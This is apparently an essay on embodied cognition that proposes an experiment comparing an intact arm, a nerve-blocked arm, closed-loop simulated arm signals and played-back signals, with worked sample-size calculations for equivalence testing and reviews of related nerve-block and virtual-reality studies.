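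Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023), in *Cardiac optogenetics*, a commentary on the study, stress that a racing heart made the mice anxious only where there was some danger. For example, when pressing a lever for water sometimes led to an electric shock, mice with racing hearts pressed it less. So the signal from the heart did more than produce fear. It seems to have affected how the mice judged their situation, which is closer to thinking than a plain feeling would be.

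Hsueh and colleagues then silenced the posterior insula, an area of the brain that processes signals from the heart. The mice's hearts still raced, but the mice went back to seeking water. All of them completed the task, and after a shock they returned to the lever almost as quickly as normal. Mice that received the same light in the insula but lacked the protein needed to silence it stayed cautious.

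This is good evidence that the heart influenced the mice's caution through the insula. It fits the first premise of the screening-off argument, that the body affects thought only by changing the brain. But one part of a process can act through another, and the influence runs in both directions, since fear also makes the heart race. An embodied theorist could therefore see the heart and the insula as two parts of one process of judging danger, and would expect silencing either part to disrupt it.

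A more telling experiment would reproduce the insula's response to a racing heart while the heart beat normally. If the mouse became just as cautious, the caution would not require the racing heart itself, which would count against a material claim about the heart. If the mouse did not, the researchers would have to check that they had reproduced the activity accurately before concluding that the racing heart was necessary.

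### The rubber hand illusion

People who control an artificial limb sometimes say that it has come to feel like their own. The rubber hand illusion shows why this feeling can't support the conclusion that the limb has become part of them or of their mind.

In 1998, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen asked ten people to sit with one hand hidden behind a screen and look at a life-sized rubber hand on the table. The experimenters stroked the real hand and the rubber hand with brushes, matching the strokes as closely as they could. After a while, people seemed to feel the touch where they saw the brush on the rubber hand, and many said that the rubber hand felt like theirs. When they later tried to indicate where their hidden hand was, they tended to place it too close to the rubber one. The illusion is much weaker if the brushes are out of step.

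The usual explanation is that the brain treats a touch it feels and a touch it sees as the same event if they happen at the same time. According to *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment*, people can also come to feel that a virtual body belongs to them when their brain signals move it, and a robot can produce a similar feeling if its movements match the ones they imagine. A feeling of ownership is therefore a fairly good sign that signals are arriving at the right time, so it would be useful for checking the timing of a closed-loop simulation.

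But the rubber hand doesn't help anyone think. However strongly a child feels that a rubber hand is their own, they can't count on its fingers if those are stuck in a fist. The child can keep a tally with pencil marks, though nobody feels that pencil marks are part of their body. So if either the hand or the marks are part of the child's adding, it is the marks.

People can also lack a feeling of ownership over parts that really are theirs. After some strokes, people insist that their own paralysed arm belongs to somebody else. People also don't feel that they own their hippocampus, though they rely on it to remember their way around.

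## What replacing a limb with simulated signals could show

This thought experiment replaces an arm with a device that simulates every signal from it. The result could refute the material claim, that the biological arm itself matters, but it could not show whether the mind is confined to the brain.

### Four conditions and three tasks

Each volunteer does the same tasks in four conditions:

1. Intact arm: the arm works normally.
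2. Blocked arm: an anaesthetic around the brachial plexus, the bundle of nerves that serves the arm, leaves the arm numb and paralysed for several hours.
3. Blocked arm with closed-loop simulation: a device reads the brain's commands to the arm and supplies the signals that a real arm would have sent back.
4. Blocked arm with playback: the device repeats signals it produced in one of the same person's practice sessions.

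The conditions take place on different days, in an order randomized for each person. A screen always hides the arm, and volunteers answer aloud so that they don't need to use their hands.

In the first task, volunteers judge whether a pictured hand is left or right. People are usually slower when the hand is in an awkward position, which *The influence of hand depiction types on behavioural patterns in laterality judgments* describes as one turned away from the middle of the body. If this slowing disappeared in one condition, volunteers might have changed how they do the task.

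The second task is arithmetic on the fingers. Adults can add five and seven in their heads, so they need a reason to use their hands. A volunteer could memorise some letters, do several sums on the fingers of the hand being tested, and then recall the letters. Having to keep the count in their head should leave less capacity for the letters. In the closed-loop condition, the volunteer tries to raise a finger and the device sends back the signals of a raised finger.

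Silent arithmetic would be a worse choice, although it shows traces of finger counting. According to *Finger-Based Numerical Training Increases Sensorimotor Activation for Arithmetic in Children*, adults find sums such as 4 + 3, which cross from one hand to the other, harder than sums such as 6 + 1. In *Incidental Counting*, Sixtus, Lindemann and Fischer (2018) had adults press five buttons in order from thumb to little finger and name a random number after each press. They named the number faster when it matched the finger's place in the count. But these effects could come entirely from links that the brain formed in childhood, so numbing the hand might not change them.

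The third task is a control unrelated to the arm, in which volunteers judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. If they get worse at this too, the cause is probably something general, such as drowsiness.

### What nerve blocks do to judgements about hands

Researchers have already compared an intact arm with a blocked one on the hand-picture task. *Impaired visual hand recognition in preoperative patients during brachial plexus anesthesia* reports an experiment with 20 people who were about to have surgery. They also did the task with the blocked arm in view. The study's supplement, *Supplemental Digital Content 2*, gives the averages:

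| | Response time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal arm | 1,191 ms | 97% |
| Blocked arm, hidden | 1,500 ms | 87% |
| Blocked arm, in view | 1,196 ms | 95% |

The block made people slower and less accurate, but seeing the arm almost completely reversed this. The arm was still numb and paralysed, so if the block had removed a working part of their thinking, looking at the arm should not have restored it. A better explanation is that the brain lacked information about where the arm was, and sight supplied it. Practice might explain some of the recovery if the trials with the arm in view usually came last.

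Another possibility is that the block creates a misleading sensation. Pettersen, Valle and colleagues (2025) questioned 14 patients during and after a similar block in *Exploring phantom phenomena following brachial plexus block in intact limbs*. Thirteen felt a phantom arm, usually within 20 to 40 minutes, and nine felt their elbow bent at a right angle, even when the real arm lay straight. Phantoms can interfere with the hand-picture task. In *Phantom limb perception interferes with motor imagery after unilateral upper-limb amputation*, amputees who felt a phantom during the task were slow, and those with more vivid phantoms were slower. Amputees who felt no phantom did about as well as people with two hands.

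Being unable to move the arm probably isn't what slows people down. *Motor imagery practice benefits during arm immobilization* found no reliable difference between people's normal response times and their response times after researchers had kept one arm still without blocking its nerves.

These studies suggest that people do the hand-picture task worse when the brain has wrong or missing information about the arm, but that they don't need a working arm to do it well. The task also seems a poor way to compare closed-loop simulation with playback. The arm in view lay still whatever the patients tried to do, so it was more like playback, yet seeing it was enough for them to do the task well. Finger counting is a better test because the right finger has to go up at the right time.

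### What each view predicts

Brain-bound theorists and defenders of the functional claim, that whatever plays the arm's role is part of the mind, expect the same results for different reasons:

| Condition | Brain-bound view | Functional claim | Material claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact arm | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Blocked arm | Worse, because the brain has lost useful signals | Worse, because the thinking has lost a part | Worse, because the thinking has lost a part |
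| Closed-loop simulation | Normal if the signals match, because the brain has all it needs | Normal if the signals match, because the simulator has become the part | Worse than normal even if the signals match |
| Playback | Worse, because the signals don't fit the brain's commands | Worse, because a recording can't do the arm's job | Worse, because the real arm is still missing |

These predictions apply to tasks that people normally do partly with the arm, such as finger counting. Under all three views, the letter task should stay the same.

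If people count as well with the simulated arm as with the real one, the material claim is false for this task, because it predicts that they would count worse with the simulated arm. This result would not distinguish the brain-bound view from the functional claim, since both predict equal performance. Poor performance with playback would not distinguish them either, because both predict that too.

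If playback worked as well as closed-loop simulation, that would be some evidence against the functional claim. A defender who said that the arm contributes by responding to commands would have to admit that it doesn't contribute to this task in that way. A brain-bound theorist could simply say that the brain needed less information than expected.

The material claim's prediction is strange, because volunteers speak their answers and the brain controls speech. Anyone who predicts a shortfall must think either that the arm also affects the brain by some route other than these signals or, as Damasio thought about the vat, that no simulation could be good enough. They could instead say that the thinking loses a part while the answers stay the same, but then the experiment can't test their claim.

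### Why a shortfall would be hard to interpret

If people did worse with the simulated arm, the most obvious explanation would be that the signals were wrong, since artificial touch and joint position sense are still crude. Even accurate signals could be confusing if they conflicted with a phantom limb, for example if a volunteer felt their missing elbow bent while the device sent the signals of a straight arm.

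The anaesthetic could also affect thinking directly. Eleven of Pettersen's 14 patients were sedated, and seven received clonidine, a drug that can cause drowsiness. Volunteers in the experiment would not need sedation, but some of the anaesthetic would still enter their blood. They could receive the same drug on the intact-arm day, injected where it would not numb the arm. Sehle, Büsching and colleagues (2016) used a simpler control, giving 31 adults an anaesthetic cream on the arm one day and a neutral cream on another, in random order. A neutral injection would be a less convincing placebo, because people can tell whether their arm is paralysed.

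An inflated cuff, which Christensen's team used, can also block the arm without the drug. In a similar experiment described in Physiology News, volunteers tried to move the blocked hand, which they couldn't see, and used their other hand to show any movement they felt. People can evidently still try to move a blocked hand, which closed-loop simulation requires. But a cuff is uncomfortable and can't stay on for long, which would leave little time for the tasks.

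Unlike a cuff, an anaesthetic leaves the arm's blood supply open. Resting muscles release different substances into the blood than working muscles do, and this could slightly affect the brain. If this difference caused a shortfall, the simulator would have left out an influence that doesn't travel along nerves. A match would also show less, because the living arm could still be contributing through the blood. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a cuff to rule this out.

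Signals from the arm normally pass through the spinal cord, whose circuits alter some of them on the way. A device that stimulates the brain directly would skip this step, so a shortfall might show only that the spinal cord does something useful, not that the flesh of the arm matters. Stimulating the arm's nerves between the block and the spinal cord would preserve this step.

People would also need time to get used to the simulated arm, since a shortfall on the first day might disappear after a month of practice. But with that much practice, people may also learn to do the task another way. ter Horst, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery*, tested Ian Waterman decades after he lost his senses of touch and position. He was worse than other people at imagining movement and relied more on visual imagery. If volunteers also came to rely more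 on visual imagery, they might do as well as before even if the simulator had not replaced anything.

Checking whether people are still slower for awkward hand positions would help detect this, but it isn't conclusive, because the man born without arms was slower for them too.

### How many people it would take to show a match

Suppose volunteers are 20 milliseconds slower with the simulated arm, and the difference is not statistically significant. This would not show that the two arms are equally good. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. With few volunteers, the same data might also be unsurprising if there were a large difference.

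An equivalence test deals with this problem:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference they would regard as important.
2. They test whether the data rule out a shortfall as large as the margin.
3. They test whether the data rule out an advantage as large as the margin.
4. If the data rule out both, they conclude that the conditions are close enough to count as equal.

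The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups' average moods differ by 0.32 points and the equivalence margin is 0.5 points. With 15 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.99 points in one direction to 0.35 in the other, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the data narrowly rule out a difference as large as 0.5.

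When each person takes part in both conditions, the approximate number of people needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the margin, measured in standard deviations of the paired differences (each person's score in one condition minus their score in the other). The value of z₁ depends on the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring a match, and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real match, called the power. For a 5% error rate and 90% power, both are 1.645, so the numerator is 3.29², or about 10.8.

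- With a margin of 0.3, n is 10.8 / 0.09, which is about 121 people.
- With a margin of 0.5, n is 10.8 / 0.25, which is about 44 people.

The nerve-block study provides a rough scale for these margins in milliseconds. The block slowed people by 309 milliseconds on average, and the study's statistics imply a standard deviation of about 160 milliseconds. If differences between the real and simulated arms varied as much, a margin of 0.3 would be 48 milliseconds, about a sixth of the block's effect, and a margin of 0.5 would be 80 milliseconds, about a quarter. The 18 laboratories that tested the effect of sentences on hand movements chose a similar threshold of 50 milliseconds.

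These sample sizes are minimums for one comparison on one task, calculated on the assumption that the true difference is exactly zero. Researchers would need more people if the simulated arm were slightly worse than the real one but still within the margin.

### Who could take part

The closed-loop condition needs an implant or something similar that can read commands to the arm and send back signals for touch and position. Few people have anything close to this. The study in which artificial touch improved control of a robotic arm had one participant, and the one in which people adjusted the stimulation to make it feel like touching a cat or a key had three. Most volunteers for such implants are also paralysed, so they have no intact arm for comparison.

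Researchers could instead test one person thousands of times. This might show a match for that person, though not for people in general. A match would still count against the claim that nobody can do the task normally without a biological arm, just as two people with facial paralysis were enough to show that imitation isn't necessary for recognising expressions.

A virtual-reality version would be much easier. Volunteers with normal arms would wear a headset that shows them their own hands through a camera, no hands, virtual hands that follow their movements, or virtual hands that replay earlier movements.

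Two experiments have tested parts of this design. In one, *The impact of a self-avatar on cognitive load in immersive virtual reality* (Steed, Pan and colleagues, 2016), people memorised pairs of letters, solved a puzzle about rotated shapes, and then recalled the letters. They remembered more if they had a virtual body and were free to move their hands. People who were free to move but couldn't see a virtual body mostly kept their hands still, so the virtual body may have helped by encouraging people to gesture.

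Pan and Steed (2019), in *Avatar Type Affects Performance of Cognitive Tasks in Virtual Reality*, repeated the task with 32 people in four groups:

| What people saw | Letters recalled | Trials with gestures, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| No virtual body | 48% | 27 |
| Virtual hands only | 59% | 74 |
| Full virtual body | About 70% | 160 |
| Their real body, without a headset | About 68% | 160 |

Pan and Steed found no significant difference between the full virtual body and the real one, and suggested that the two are effectively similar for this task. But each group had only eight people. If scores in both groups had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, the true difference could easily be as large as 10 points, nearly half the gap between a full virtual body and none. A larger experiment could test each person in every condition, and finding 121 people with normal arms would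 not be hard.

Virtual reality replaces only the sight of the hands. The real hands still move and send signals, so a match would show only that people don't need to *see* their real hands to get the benefit. It would not refute the material claim about the arm.

Patients whose arms are numbed by nerve blocks for surgery could provide a closer test. Pettersen's team recommends studying them because they are much easier to find than amputees, and says Sweden has about 27,000 hand and arm operations a year. Researchers could place a virtual arm where a patient's blocked arm lies and test whether seeing it improves the patient's judgements of pictured hands as much as seeing the real arm does. This would still simulate only the sight of the arm, but the real arm would no longer be sending its usual signals.

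### What each side would have to accept in advance

Ostarek and Bottini recommend strong inference, in which researchers list the rival hypotheses, design a test that would exclude at least one, carry it out properly, and repeat the process with those that remain. The four-condition experiment could exclude the material claim, but only if the claim's defenders said beforehand which tasks need a biological arm and how large the shortfall would be, and agreed that a match within the margin would prove them wrong.

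Brain-bound theorists would have to agree on how to check the simulated signals before anyone saw the results. Otherwise they could blame any shortfall on poor signals. The check might require volunteers to judge the position of a simulated finger as accurately as that of a real one, and the brain's touch area to respond similarly to both. Even with good signals, a shortfall would not refute the brain-bound view, because its defenders could say that the arm influences the brain by another route, such as the blood. They would need to say what result, if any, would convince them that some thinking happens outside the brain.

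A simulated hand makes one such test possible. Suppose a volunteer is counting on the simulated hand and has three fingers raised. The device stops sending signals for a second or two, then resumes with only two raised. If the volunteer continues from two without noticing, their answer depended on the count in the device rather than a separate count in their head. If they notice the change or give the right answer anyway, they probably had their own count and used the fingers at most as a backup.

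A defender of the functional claim could agree in advance that a person who keeps their own count is not using the fingers as part of their memory. A brain-bound theorist could agree that if the count is only in the device, some of the remembering happens there. If both agreed to these terms, the result would support one side or the other.

The brain-bound theorist has little reason to agree, however, since they can describe the device as a notepad that someone altered while the volunteer wasn't looking. Baumgartner and Wilutzky expect this kind of stalemate. But the brain-bound theorist must still answer the parity principle, since a store in the brain that did the same job would presumably count as part of the adding.
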